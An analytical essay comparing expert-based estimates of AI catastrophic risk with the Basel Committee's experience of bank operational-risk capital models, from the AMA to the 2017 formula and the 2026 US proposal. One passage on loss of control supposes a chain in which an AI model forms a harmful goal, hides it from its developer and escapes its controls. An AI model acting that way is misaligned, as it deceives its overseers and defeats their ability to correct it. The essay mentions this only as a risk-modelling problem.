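Suppose a risk estimate is the product of five factors, each of which could be three times too high or too low. If all five are three times too low, the estimate is too low by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. The logarithms of the errors add, and the uncertainty in a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. The estimate is then uncertain by a factor of 3<sup>√5</sup>, or about 12, at the same level of confidence.

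Suppose the best estimate for a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 a year:

| How the five errors are related | Uncertainty either way | Range for the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Factor of 12 | 1 in 1.2 million to 1 in 8,600 |
| Moderately related (correlation of 0.5) | Factor of 70 | 1 in 7 million to 1 in 1,400 |
| Moving together | Factor of 243 | 1 in 24 million to 1 in 410 |

The best estimate is well below a risk threshold of 1 in 10,000 a year. But the top of the range is above it, even if the errors are independent.

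The cyber study's baseline gives a more extreme example. The expected damage is about $29,000 a year if every factor and step takes its low value, and about $16 billion a year if they all take their high values. Nobody thinks either combination is likely, but the range would be very wide even if the errors were only partly correlated.

Some of the errors are probably related. An expert who overrates AI's usefulness for breaking into a network will probably overrate it for later steps too. Barrett and colleagues allow for this by taking all the factors in each draw from the same expert. That doesn't help if the whole group is wrong in the same direction, which is possible when nine people look at the same benchmarks and baseline.

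The factors may also be related. Murray and colleagues say that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but they do not model this link. If AI doubles the chance of success and the number of attackers then doubles too, the damage quadruples rather than doubling.

### One large question or many small ones

A simpler approach would be to tell the experts what a new model can do and ask how much damage it will cause in a year. The main argument for this is that experts can consider anything they think is important, whereas a formula includes only what its designers put in. For example, experts could consider that attacks may multiply once criminals find them profitable. They could also consider that companies may spend more on security as their losses rise, or use the same AI to find and fix their own flaws, and that criminals may run out of easy targets.

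SaferAI's cyber models leave out most of these reactions. They assume that defences stay the same while attackers improve, partly because Barrett and colleagues expect attackers to adopt AI faster. They also assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities. To show that its safeguards keep the risk below a threshold, a developer would have to add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets around them. A reactor model made of many small parts can capture knowledge that no single expert has, because engineers know how the pumps and valves connect. This is harder to do for cybercrime, because criminals and their victims keep changing how the parts of an attack connect.

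SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. They also cite older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, though they concede this may not apply to their kind of model. Agreement on the parts isn't very reassuring, because experts who agree on every part may still disagree about the total. In that case they must disagree about the formula that combines the parts, and a result that uses only the agreed parts hides that disagreement.

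A better argument for small questions is that they show where the risk comes from. If most of the added damage depends on one step, companies can strengthen their defences there and researchers can design a test for it. A single figure for total damage doesn't identify that step. It can also hide the fact that one expert was thinking of hospitals and another of power stations.

Murray and colleagues accept that dividing an attack into smaller steps involves a trade-off. Each further division leaves out some ways an attack could happen that an expert might have allowed for in a broader answer. Experts may also imagine different methods for each step, so that their combined estimates do not describe any attack that could really take place.

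Splitting an estimate into components is worthwhile only if the components are easier to estimate than the total and their errors have different causes. Suppose experts can estimate the total directly to within a factor of 20. If they instead multiply estimates of five components, each uncertain by a factor of 3, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 12 if the errors are independent and 243 if they move together.

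The most sensible course is to ask both kinds of question and investigate when the answers differ. SaferAI's researchers would like to do this when they have the time and money. For a risk threshold, the direct estimate deserves at least as much weight, because the threshold concerns the total and the formula leaves out many reactions. But neither approach has a good track record. The researchers have not yet tested their models against actual incidents, and Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on harm that can be traced to AI.

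Cyberattacks are common enough that a model's predictions can be compared with recorded losses. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly loss figures don't change, the researchers should revisit their assumptions. A failed prediction like this would be more informative than another round of expert estimates. But this comparison would mostly test predictions about ordinary attacks, and a model could get those right and still be wrong about the largest ones.

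### Biological weapons and loss of control

Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover biological weapons and loss of control as well. SaferAI has started applying it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The four factors carry over fairly well to weapons. They become the number of people who try to build one, the number of attempts each person makes, the share of attempts that succeed, and the number of people killed by each success. Laboratory trials like the one by Hong and colleagues can provide evidence about one step, though theirs was too small to give a precise answer.

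The baseline is much weaker than for ransomware because biological attacks are so rare. Their rarity still puts an upper limit on the baseline rate. If a model's factors imply one mass-casualty attack a year without AI, some of those factors must be too high. Fewer people also understand both AI and biology than understand both AI and computer security, so a panel of nine may be hard to assemble.

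The method fits loss of control least well. AI creates this danger, so there is no baseline without AI to estimate, and there are no past attackers to count. SaferAI is pursuing a more qualitative approach for this risk. A developer could still write down a chain of steps, such as a model forming a harmful goal, hiding it from its developer and escaping its controls, and ask experts for the probability of each. But a model capable of the later steps would probably also be better at the earlier ones, so the experts' errors would likely be correlated, and there is no record of past cases to correct them.

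## Why did similar banks get different numbers?

In 2008 the Basel Committee collected losses, scenarios and capital figures from 121 banks in 17 countries, including 42 that used the AMA. The AMA banks followed the same rules and aimed at the same 99.9% standard, so supervisors could compare their results.

### Capital compared with income

The Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009) puts the typical AMA bank's operational risk capital at 10.8% of its gross income. The middle half of these banks ranged from 8.4% to 13.8%. For a bank with gross income of €10 billion, that is €840 million to €1.38 billion. Banks that used the simpler formulas held more capital relative to income, with a median of 12.8%, and their middle half ranged more narrowly, from 11.3% to 15.0%.

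AMA banks held less capital relative to income than other banks, even though they reported more large losses for their size. The Basel Committee pointed out that AMA banks were generally larger and more complex and had kept loss records for longer, so they may simply have missed fewer losses. The Committee had also designed the AMA to require less capital than the formulas.

Some of the spread was surely due to real differences in risk, but it is hard to say how much. Japanese AMA banks held capital equal to 12.4% of income and European ones 10.7%, which is fairly close. Yet for each loss above €100,000 in a year, the typical Japanese bank held €87 million in capital and the typical European bank €12.5 million. Japanese banks had recorded few losses, but without a measure of true risk, nobody could tell whether they were safer and held far too much capital or had been lucky and held about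 the right amount.

### How the banks built their models

As part of the same exercise, the Basel Committee surveyed the 42 AMA banks about their methods. It found large differences in nearly every part of the model except the frequency distribution, for which 93% used the Poisson:

| Modelling choice | What the banks did |
|---|---|
| Number of loss cells | From 1 to more than 3,000, with nearly half using 20 or fewer |
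| Severity distribution | About a third used a lognormal for all losses, and about a third used a generalised Pareto for the largest ones |
| Dependence between cells | 29% did not model it, and 40% relied at least partly on expert judgement |
| Share of capital due to scenarios (median, where used directly) | 84% in Japan, 64% in Europe, 50% in Australia, 33% in North America |

The number of cells can change the capital requirement even when the losses stay the same. If the invented bank puts its ten losses a year into one cell, it needs $1 billion. If it divides them equally among 20 cells, keeps the same tail index and adds up the separate requirements, it needs $2.1 billion. With 1,000 cells, it would need $5.6 billion. A single cell gives the lowest figure because it treats all the losses as independent. Supervisors suspected that the number of cells reflected modellers' preferences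 as much as differences in risk.

The median bank that adjusted its total for dependence between cells held 22% less capital than simple addition would have required and 8% more than full independence would have. These figures suggest that the dependence assumption alone could change capital by about 40%. The most common method of linking the cells, the Gaussian copula, treats the most extreme losses in different cells as nearly independent. The Basel Committee warned that this method might understate the chance of several disasters at once.

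Banks also differed in what they counted as a loss. A bank that lost €100 million and recovered €60 million could enter either €100 million or €40 million in its model. Banks started counting lawsuits at different stages, and legal losses were often the largest. They also chose different minimum sizes for recording a loss. A low cut-off provides more data, but mostly on small losses, which may have little in common with large ones.

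Scenarios differed even more. The interquartile range was 41 to 600 for the number of scenarios a bank used, and €25 million to €318 million for its largest scenario. Banks of different sizes should have different worst cases, but the regional pattern is harder to justify. Moving from New York to Tokyo would not change a bank's risk of a rogue trader, but the bank would probably base much more of its capital on expert judgement.

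The Basel Committee concluded in 2009 that banks with similar risks could end up with different amounts of capital. In *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), it blamed the wide range of modelling practices for making banks' capital figures more variable and eroding confidence in them. When it announced its proposal to end the AMA, the Committee (2016) added that the approach had left some banks with too little capital.

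### Two curves for the same losses

Competent modellers can disagree, for example, about which severity distribution to use. Suppose one modeller describes the invented bank's losses with the usual Pareto curve, which has a minimum of $1 million and a tail index of 0.75. Another uses a lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, and gives it the same median ($1.7 million) and 99th percentile ($32 million).

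With ten losses a year, the capital requirement is roughly the 99.99th percentile of a single loss, which is $1 billion on the Pareto curve. For the lognormal, the logarithm of the loss in millions follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.520 and a standard deviation of 1.261. The 99.99th percentile of a bell curve is 3.719 standard deviations above its mean, so the capital requirement is *e*<sup>0.520 + 1.261 × 3.719</sup>, or about $183 million.

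| Share of losses that are larger | Pareto | Matched lognormal | Lognormal for losses above $1 million only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 in 10 | $5.6 million | $8.5 million | $5.4 million |
| 1 in 100 | $32 million | $32 million | $21 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $178 million | $83 million | $65 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $183 million | $180 million |

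Under the Pareto curve, a loss that is ten times rarer is always 5.6 times larger. Under a lognormal, this multiple shrinks as losses get rarer, so the two curves diverge quickly beyond the range of the data.

A bank with complete records could reject the matched lognormal, because that curve puts about a third of losses below $1 million and the Pareto curve puts none there. But many banks fitted a curve only to losses above a cut-off. The last column shows a lognormal fitted this way, which follows the Pareto curve closely for all but the largest losses. If the Pareto curve is the true one, the bank's 100 losses would typically give odds of only about 2 to 1 in its favour over this lognormal. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take more than 400 losses, or over 40 years of records. The bank therefore has to choose between $1 billion and $180 million largely on grounds other than its loss data.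 Sampling error in the tail index adds further uncertainty.

One of those grounds was whether the distribution produced a realistic capital figure, a criterion the Basel Committee's survey lists from earlier research by Dutta and Perry. It is sensible to reject a distribution that gives an absurd result, but if many modellers discard results that look too high or too low, their banks' figures will cluster around whatever they and their supervisors expected. This may partly explain the fairly modest spread in the 2008 data, so that spread is weak evidence that the figures were right.

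### Who gained from a low number

A bank that chose the lognormal in this example would need about $820 million less capital. If shareholders' money costs the bank five percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the choice would save it about $41 million a year.

Choosing among models can bias the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose a bank tries five reasonable models with independent errors, each typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If it adopts the one with the lowest estimate, it will typically hold about 45% of the capital it needs. Every model might pass a technical review, because the bias comes from choosing the lowest estimate.

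*Is Operational Risk Regulation Forward-looking and Sensitive to Current Risks?* (Migueis, 2018) describes the AMA as prone to gaming. Banks wanted to hold less capital, and they also worried that a frank estimate of a lawsuit's potential cost could become public and increase what they had to pay. An AI developer that writes down a high probability of mass casualties has much the same worry.

The evidence of biased estimates is better for credit risk, where defaults are common enough to check a model. *Forward-looking and Incentive-compatible Operational Risk Capital Framework* (Migueis, 2017) cites one study in which banks' models systematically underestimated default rates, and another in which banks short of capital estimated lower default probabilities than well-capitalised banks did. Banks had the same motive to underestimate operational risk and were less likely to be caught, though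 these studies don't prove that they did so.

US regulators responded in 2011 and 2014 with guidance that, in effect, banks' estimates should generally not fall below those from a model of their own past losses. This made it harder for banks to choose a favourable model, but it also tied their capital to past losses, even from businesses they had left.

Banks complained about this, but Migueis explains why the regulators had a valid concern. After a huge loss, a bank usually fixes the cause or leaves the business, so it can always argue that the loss is no longer relevant. If it may remove such losses from its data immediately, its model will always underestimate risk, because losses from its new businesses take years to appear. An AI developer that drops each incident from its risk estimate after patching the cause would make the same mistake.

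### The case for letting models differ

Banks had a reasonable defence. Peters and colleagues argue that losses may follow different distributions at banks of different sizes, in different countries and with different practices, so a method that treats them alike will be wrong for many of them. The Australian Bankers' Association (2016) accepted that a simple formula might suit most banks, but not those with enough data and experience to build a method more sensitive to their own risks.

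Using several models also protects against a shared error. Suppose regulators require every bank to use a tail index of 0.75, but the true figure is 0.85. Every bank like the invented one then holds $1 billion but needs $2.5 billion. If banks choose their own figures, some will hold enough. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), a report on models of trading losses, also treats some variety as desirable because identical models could make the financial system less stable.

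But a variety of models protects the system only if some of them overestimate the risk. When every bank prefers a low answer, their models can differ widely and still all underestimate it.

Some critics of the AMA's variability wanted to keep the models but give banks fewer choices in building them. Peters and colleagues proposed standardising parts of the AMA. Ames and colleagues suggested that regulators set the shape of the tail, using data from all the banks they supervise, while each bank estimated the scale from its own losses. Banks would no longer make the choice that most affects capital, and would estimate something their data could support. All the banks could still share an error in the tail's shape, but a regulator has less reason than a bank to choose a low figure.

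### Making an honest estimate the cheapest one

Migueis proposed changing what banks gain from a low estimate. His idea was to let each bank use any model it liked, but to ask for the 95% quantile, a yearly loss that it should exceed once in 20 years. The bank would hold twice its estimate as capital. If the year's losses exceeded the estimate, it would have to hold an extra $40 the following year for every dollar of the excess:

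capital this year = 2 × this year's estimate + 40 × (last year's loss − last year's estimate, if positive)

With a factor of 40, a bank minimizes its average capital by reporting the true 95% quantile of its losses. Raising the estimate by $1 adds $2 to the capital it must hold now, but cuts next year's capital by $40 if losses exceed the estimate. Raising the estimate therefore lowers average capital as long as the chance of exceeding it is more than 2/40, or 5%. At the true 95% quantile, that chance is exactly 5%.

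In his example, a bank loses $800 million in an average year and has a 95% quantile of $2.5 billion. It holds $5 billion in most years, but a very bad year could push its requirement above $100 billion. Migueis therefore suggests a version with caps that spread the penalty over time. In that version, average capital is $8.3 billion if the bank honestly reports its 95% quantile, $9.0 billion if it reports its 90% quantile instead, and $9.2 billion if it reports its 98% quantile.

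The caps weaken the scheme more than these figures show. A bank that reports zero holds $9.4 billion on average, only 13% more than an honest bank, and holds it later. Migueis acknowledges that a bank that prefers to hold capital later would probably underestimate unless regulators added another penalty. Banks may also doubt that a regulator would impose a huge requirement on a bank that has just suffered a huge loss. The proposal had won few supporters, according to *Op risk capital fight a limp political thriller*, a trade press article that describes Migueis as an architect of the formula meant to replace the AMA.

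The scheme works only if the loss is moderately rare. For a once-in-a-thousand-years estimate, the penalty would have to be at least 1,000 times the excess, and a regulator would wait a thousand years on average to apply it. A similar rule could give AI developers a reason to forecast frequent events honestly, such as how many serious incidents they will report next year. It could not do the same for a catastrophe that might destroy the company or the regulator.

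### Forecasters disagree even more about AI

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), 169 people spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer.

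The institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. This is similar to the problem of the bank with two curves, because people can disagree widely about the worst case and still expect nearly the same things in the next few years.

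The institute later checked the tournament's near-term questions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is slight evidence that the experts are better at forecasting the speed of progress, but it doesn't show which group is right about catastrophe.

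Narrower questions give answers closer to a usable threshold. In a 2025 study by the institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% with a set of safeguards. These estimates are for a specific harm, period and condition, but they are medians, and the experts may have disagreed widely.

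A developer could exploit that disagreement without misreporting anyone's view. Suppose it asks ten experts to estimate a risk, and eight say 0.1% while two say 20%. The median is 0.1%, the geometric mean is 0.3% and the ordinary average is 4.1%. If the threshold is 1%, the developer passes with the median or the geometric mean and fails with the average. The developer could also choose which experts to invite, which baseline to use and which scenarios to leave out.

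At present, little would stop AI developers from choosing methods that give favourable results. Banks needed a supervisor's approval for their models and still had room to choose favourable ones, while AI developers mostly set their own methods and acceptance criteria. METR's reviewers doubted that a riskier model from Anthropic would have received a worse rating. Developers could at least commit to a method before they see the result, and publish the results of every method they tried. An outside body could also choose the experts and the rule for combining their answers. Committing to a method is a weak safeguard on its own, because a developer can often guess in advance which one will give a favourable result.

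### Giving everyone the same portfolio

The Basel Committee separated differences in models from differences in risk by giving banks identical invented portfolios of shares, bonds, currencies and other assets, and asking each bank to calculate the market risk with its own model. *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (Basel Committee, 2013) describes the first exercise, which involved 15 banks. The second involved 17 banks and 42 portfolios, some of them much more complex.

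For the two most diversified portfolios in the second exercise, the standard deviation of the capital requirements was between 24% and 30% of the average. If the average requirement was €100 million, many banks' requirements would have been between €70 million and €130 million for the same assets. Results for single positions sometimes differed far more, and complex products tended to produce more variation.

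The Basel Committee also looked for the causes. Supervisors visited six of the banks to question them about their models, then recalculated the results using the same length of data and the same methods for scaling losses to a longer period and reading off the quantile. This removed about a third of the variation. The rest came from differences in the histories of gains and losses that banks had calculated for the same portfolios. Banks also disagreed about how much risk cancels out when positions are combined. On the largest portfolio, one bank's standard model cut the sum of the separate risks by 60% and another's by 87%, leaving the first with three times as much risk as the second.

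Market risk models are relatively easy to check, because banks can compare them with prices from every trading day. Even for these models, the Committee did not try to judge which were right.

In an equivalent test for AI, several teams would receive the same file on one model. The file would contain the model's test results, a description of its safeguards, data on how people use it and a precise definition of the harm to be estimated. Each team would use its own method to estimate the probability of that harm over the next year, without seeing the other teams' work. The teams should include the developer, an outside evaluator and some people with no stake in the release.

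The organisers would also collect intermediate estimates, such as the number of likely attackers and the chance that a safeguard fails. They could then give every team the same baseline and rerun the calculation, and repeat this separately for the list of scenarios and the rule for combining experts' estimates. If one of these changes brought the answers much closer together, regulators would know which choice to standardise. SaferAI's cyber study did a small part of this by having human and simulated experts assess the same ransomware scenario.

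A second file could describe the same model with one safeguard secretly switched off. If a team's estimate hardly changed, its method would not be responding to risk, however precise its output. This scenario is realistic, since Anthropic had an eleven-month gap in its biological safeguards.

Suppose eight teams estimate the yearly chance that an AI model causes a catastrophe, and their answers range from 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, whether the model passed would depend on which team made the estimate. The model would pass a limit of 1 in 500 on every team's estimate, but few people would accept that much risk every year. Closer agreement would make a stricter limit easier to apply, though all eight teams could still have overlooked the same danger.

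## What did the Basel Committee put in place of banks' models?

The Basel Committee replaced the AMA with a formula that uses figures from a bank's accounts and, if the national regulator wishes, its past losses. The Committee had not originally planned to replace the AMA. Its October 2014 review covered only the simpler methods, which set a bank's capital requirement as a percentage of its gross income.

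### How a repair became a replacement

Operational losses became more frequent and more severe in the 2008 crisis, but capital under the simpler methods had "remained stable or even fallen", according to the 2014 review, which Peters and colleagues quote. A bank's gross income tends to drop in a crisis, so its capital requirement could fall just as it faced more lawsuits. The Committee had not recalibrated the percentages since 2004. It also concluded that operational risk grows faster than a bank's size, whereas the Basic Indicator Approach set every bank's requirement at 15% of gross income.

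To design a better formula, the Committee used the kind of model it later abolished. It fitted four severity distributions to the losses of many banks, assumed the number of losses followed a Poisson distribution, and estimated each bank's 99.9% quantile with the single-loss approximation. It then built the formula from the combination of accounting items that best predicted those quantiles. Peters and colleagues object that this method treats all banks' losses as if they came from the same population, regardless of each bank's business or country.

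In March 2016 the Basel Committee went further and proposed one formula for every bank, with no option to use a model. It said that the models were too complex, that their results varied too much, and that some banks that used them held too little capital. In the Committee's announcement, its chairman, Stefan Ingves, said he expected a "relatively neutral impact on capital" for most banks but that an increase for some was inevitable. Banks had three months to comment.

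### The 2016 proposal

The formula starts from a business indicator, a measure of how much business a bank does. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, describe its three parts, each averaged over three years:

- Interest, leases and dividends: mainly the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays.
- Services: the larger of fee income and fee expenses, plus the larger of other income and other expenses.
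- Trading and investments: the year's net gain or loss, with a loss counted as a positive number.

The last part corrects a fault in gross income. If a bank's traders make €500 million one year and lose €500 million the next, the loss reduces gross income, and with it the capital requirement, even though the traders were just as busy. The business indicator counts €500 million in both years.

The 2016 proposal applied rising marginal rates to the indicator, much like income tax brackets. The rate was 11% on the first €1 billion and rose through three intermediate bands to 29% on anything above €30 billion. The result is the business indicator component, or BIC.

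For banks with an indicator above €1 billion, the Committee then adjusted the charge for losses over the previous ten years. It multiplied average yearly losses by 7, then added 7 times the part from losses above €10 million and 5 times the part from losses above €100 million. Each euro lost in a €200 million lawsuit therefore counted 19 times, compared with 7 times for a euro lost to card fraud. The Committee called this total the loss component (LC) and used a logarithm to limit its effect on the final requirement.

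### What the critics found

Peters and colleagues tested the proposal on simulated banks whose true risk never changed. They kept the business indicator at €2 billion, drew 1,000 years of losses and recalculated capital each year. A bank's requirement could more than double from one year to the next. Two banks with the same risk could have requirements that differed by more than a factor of two, just because one had been luckier.

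The formula was unstable mainly for banks with very large losses for their size. The largest swings came from a bank with a €2 billion indicator that lost at least €769 million in an average year. The Committee calibrated the formula so that a typical bank's loss component would equal its BIC, but this bank's loss component was at least 20 times its BIC. In the milder of the two tests, the requirement for a medium-sized bank losing €136 million a year stayed within about 20% of its long-run average.

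Peters and colleagues also criticized the formula for ignoring scenarios, other banks' losses, and the condition of a bank's controls. A bank could therefore take on new risks without any immediate effect on its capital.

Mignola and colleagues, who worked at Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, focused on how weakly the formula responded to losses. They compared two banks with the same business indicator and the same average losses, one with only small losses and the other with only losses above €100 million. The second bank's requirement was at most 50% higher. They calculated that under a model like those used for the AMA, requirements for banks at the extremes could differ by a factor of more than 30.

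That comparison makes the models look a little better than they are, because a bank's choice of curve could change its result by a factor of five or more even when the risk was the same. But a bank exposed to rare, enormous losses surely needs more than 1.5 times the capital of one that suffers only card fraud and clerical errors.

They also disputed the claim that a formula makes banks comparable. Every bank would do the same calculation, but two banks with similar losses could have very different business indicators and so very different requirements. In a survey of 54 banks by the ORX consortium, losses and business indicators were strongly correlated, but with a good deal of scatter. Mignola and colleagues then simulated banks with realistic combinations of losses and business volume. Among banks with the same loss profile, the formula's results varied more than those of a simple model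 fitted to each bank's losses.

This result depends on the model having the right family of curves, which real banks could not count on. The simulated losses came from a lognormal distribution, and the model fitted a lognormal. Still, the simulation does show that using the same formula everywhere does not guarantee equal capital for equal risk.

Perhaps the most important finding by Mignola and colleagues is that the proposed formula protected banks to very different degrees. When they compared its results with the true loss distributions of their simulated banks, some requirements covered only a once-in-100-years loss and others covered more than a once-in-a-million-years loss. The AMA aimed at the 99.9% quantile, however badly it estimated it. The formula had no such target, so a supervisor could no longer state how safe the requirement was supposed to make a bank.

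### The formula of December 2017

The Committee published its final standard in December 2017. It kept the business indicator but cut the number of rates from five to three:

| Part of the business indicator | Rate |
|---|---|
| Up to €1 billion | 12% |
| €1 billion to €30 billion | 15% |
| Above €30 billion | 18% |

Each rate applies only to the part of the indicator within its band. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion has a BIC of 12% of the first billion plus 15% of the second, or €120 million + €150 million = €270 million.

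The loss component is now simply 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over ten years. The standard combines it with the BIC in the internal loss multiplier (ILM):

ILM = ln(*e* − 1 + (LC/BIC)<sup>0.8</sup>)

capital = BIC × ILM

The constant *e* − 1, about 1.72, makes the multiplier 1 when LC equals BIC. A bank with typical losses for its size therefore holds capital equal to its BIC, and the requirement rises or falls with its losses. For banks with an indicator of €1 billion or less, the multiplier is normally fixed at 1.

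For the bank with the €2 billion indicator, losses of €18 million a year are typical, because 15 × €18 million equals its BIC of €270 million. If its losses are twice that, (LC/BIC)<sup>0.8</sup> is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74, and the multiplier is ln(1.72 + 1.74) = 1.24.

| Average yearly losses | LC | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 0.54 | €146 million |
| €9 million | €135 million | 0.83 | €224 million |
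| €18 million | €270 million | 1.00 | €270 million |
| €36 million | €540 million | 1.24 | €335 million |
| €90 million | €1.35 billion | 1.68 | €452 million |
| €180 million | €2.7 billion | 2.08 | €562 million |

Losses ten times the typical level only double a bank's capital requirement. A bank with no recorded losses must still hold capital equal to more than half its BIC, which makes sense because ten years without losses is weak evidence about the risk of rare ones.

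For the invented bank from earlier sections, the formula requires less capital than the bank's model did, and the requirement changes less when a single large loss is added or removed. If the bank has a business indicator of €2 billion, and a dollar is treated as equal to a euro, its average annual loss of 40 million leads to a requirement of about 347 million, compared with 1 billion under the model. Deleting the largest loss from its records lowers the formula's figure by only about 3%, whereas it lowered the model's by a quarter. Adding a loss of 1 billion raises the formula's figure by 50%, compared with about 80% for the model.

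If the bank's curve is right, a single loss exceeds the formula's 347 million about once in 240 years, so the formula falls well short of the old 99.9% standard. But the bank's ten years of data were consistent with a requirement anywhere from 260 million to 3.9 billion, so nobody could use them to show that 347 million was too little. The formula's result is stable largely because it does not estimate the tail.

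Because the calculation covers ten years of losses, a loss of 1 billion raises a bank's requirement for ten years. The requirement then drops, whether or not the bank has fixed the cause.

### Which objections the Committee met

| | March 2016 proposal | December 2017 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Rates on the business indicator | 11%, 15%, 19%, 23% and 29% | 12%, 15% and 18% |
| Charge on a €40 billion indicator, before losses | €9.2 billion | €6.3 billion |
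| Weight on average yearly losses | 7 to 19, depending on their size | 15 for all losses |
| Use of past losses by larger banks | Required | Each country decides |

The flatter rates largely resolved one complaint by Peters and colleagues, that a group could need more capital than its parts would separately. Under the 2016 rates, two banks with indicators of €10 billion each would have had a combined charge of €3.5 billion before any adjustment for losses, rising to €4.0 billion if they merged. Under the 2017 rates, the same merger adds only 1% to the charge, though the effect is still noticeable for the very largest banks.

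The new multiplier is also somewhat steadier for large banks. If a bank with a €20 billion indicator and typical losses suffers a single loss of €5 billion, its requirement rises by about 50% under the 2017 standard, compared with about 60% under the 2016 proposal.

Critics wanted the formula to be more sensitive to risk, but the Committee made it less so. The 2016 proposal gave extra weight to large losses, so a bank with a few large losses could need up to 50% more capital than one with the same total in small losses. Under the final standard, the two banks hold the same capital. Card fraud that costs €20 million every year counts as much as one €200 million lawsuit in ten years, although the lawsuit is better evidence that the bank could suffer a far larger loss.

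The other complaints still apply, because the standard leaves out scenarios, other banks' losses and the state of a bank's controls, and has no stated probability. Better controls may eventually lower a bank's capital requirement by reducing its recorded losses, but only if its regulator uses the multiplier.

### How past losses dropped out

The 2017 standard lets a national regulator set the multiplier at 1 for every bank in its country. Capital then depends only on the business indicator, so the bank in the table above holds €270 million whether it loses nothing or €180 million a year.

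The European Union chose this option in rules that took effect in January 2025, although it still requires larger banks to record their losses. The United Kingdom made the same choice in rules due to take effect in January 2027. For these banks, capital for operational risk is once again a percentage of business volume, between 12% and 18%. The new indicator is better designed than gross income, but the approach is similar to the one regulators knew in 2004.

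Capital requirements also became harder to compare across countries. If one country uses the multiplier and another does not, identical banks with twice the typical losses hold €335 million in the first and €270 million in the second. *U-turn on SMA comparability sparks anger*, a trade press article, reports that some practitioners despaired over the Committee's retreat from a risk-sensitive formula, while others saw a chance for national regulators to revive more intuitive methods.

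US banking agencies first proposed, in 2023, to use the multiplier with a floor of 1, so that past losses could raise a bank's capital requirement but never lower it. Banks objected strongly to the whole package of capital rules, and in March 2026 the agencies withdrew it and issued a new one. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) reports that the new proposal drops the multiplier. The new proposal also lets banks subtract expenses from income outside lending, whereas the 2023 version counted gross amounts and produced much higher charges.

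According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen, the industry had argued that a bank's past losses did not reliably predict future ones. Research by Curti and Migueis is evidence against this, and it found the number of past losses especially informative. The industry's argument is stronger against the Basel multiplier than against using past losses in general, because the multiplier ignores the number of losses and uses their total value, which one lawsuit can dominate.

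Another reasonable argument for leaving losses out is that banks may then record them more honestly. A bank that must hold more capital for every loss it records has a reason to record fewer, or to delay admitting that a lawsuit will be expensive. Setting the multiplier at 1 removes that reason, although the records then no longer affect the bank's minimum capital. The agencies asked for comments on whether to restore the multiplier.

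The agencies did use past losses elsewhere in the proposal. Large banks had reported relatively low losses from investment management, investment services such as holding securities for clients, and treasury services other than lending. They therefore proposed to count only 30% of the income and expenses from these activities. At a rate of 15%, $1 billion of net income from these activities would add $45 million to a bank's charge instead of $150 million.

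So a bank would get a lower capital requirement if losses in its line of business were low across the industry, but not if only its own losses were low. This is statistically defensible, since pooled losses are a better guide to a line of business than one bank's ten-year record. But a badly run asset manager would get the same reduction as a well-run one.

### The effect on American banks

The proposal would apply to the nine largest and most internationally active US banking groups, and smaller ones could opt in. A bank would multiply its BIC by 12.5 to get its risk-weighted assets for operational risk (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules to Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*). Total capital must be at least 8% of risk-weighted assets, and 8% of 12.5 is 1, so the minimum capital for operational risk equals the BIC.

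Whether this raises or lowers the charge depends on what it is compared with. The agencies estimate, in figures Debevoise reproduces, that the nine groups' operational risk-weighted assets would fall from $1,745 billion under the current model-based rules to $927 billion under the proposal. At 8% of those assets, capital would fall from about $140 billion to $74 billion.

But the models had mostly stopped determining how much capital these banks held. Current US rules require the banks to calculate capital in two ways and meet the stricter result. One calculation uses their models. The other doesn't, and it has no separate charge for operational risk, although the Federal Reserve's stress tests add to the requirement by projecting operational losses in a recession. Across the nine groups, the calculation without the models was stricter, requiring a total of $858 billion in common equity (shareholders'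 funds), compared with $764 billion using the models.

The agencies estimate that the charge for operational risk would rise about 15% above the requirement that actually applied, from $113 billion to $130 billion of common equity. This estimate combines the effects of the new formula with those of planned changes to the stress tests and to a surcharge on the largest banks.

Staff told the Board that lower projected losses in the stress tests would roughly offset the higher requirements for operational and market risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026). Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, asked how the whole set of capital changes would affect the likelihood of bank failures. Although the Fed has decades of data on bank failures, the staff member who replied gave no figure and said the likelihood could increase by "an immaterial amount".

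The Board voted 6–1 to put the proposals out for comment. Haas and colleagues report that Michael Barr, who voted against, said the package contained more than 20 significant reductions from the Basel minimum standards.

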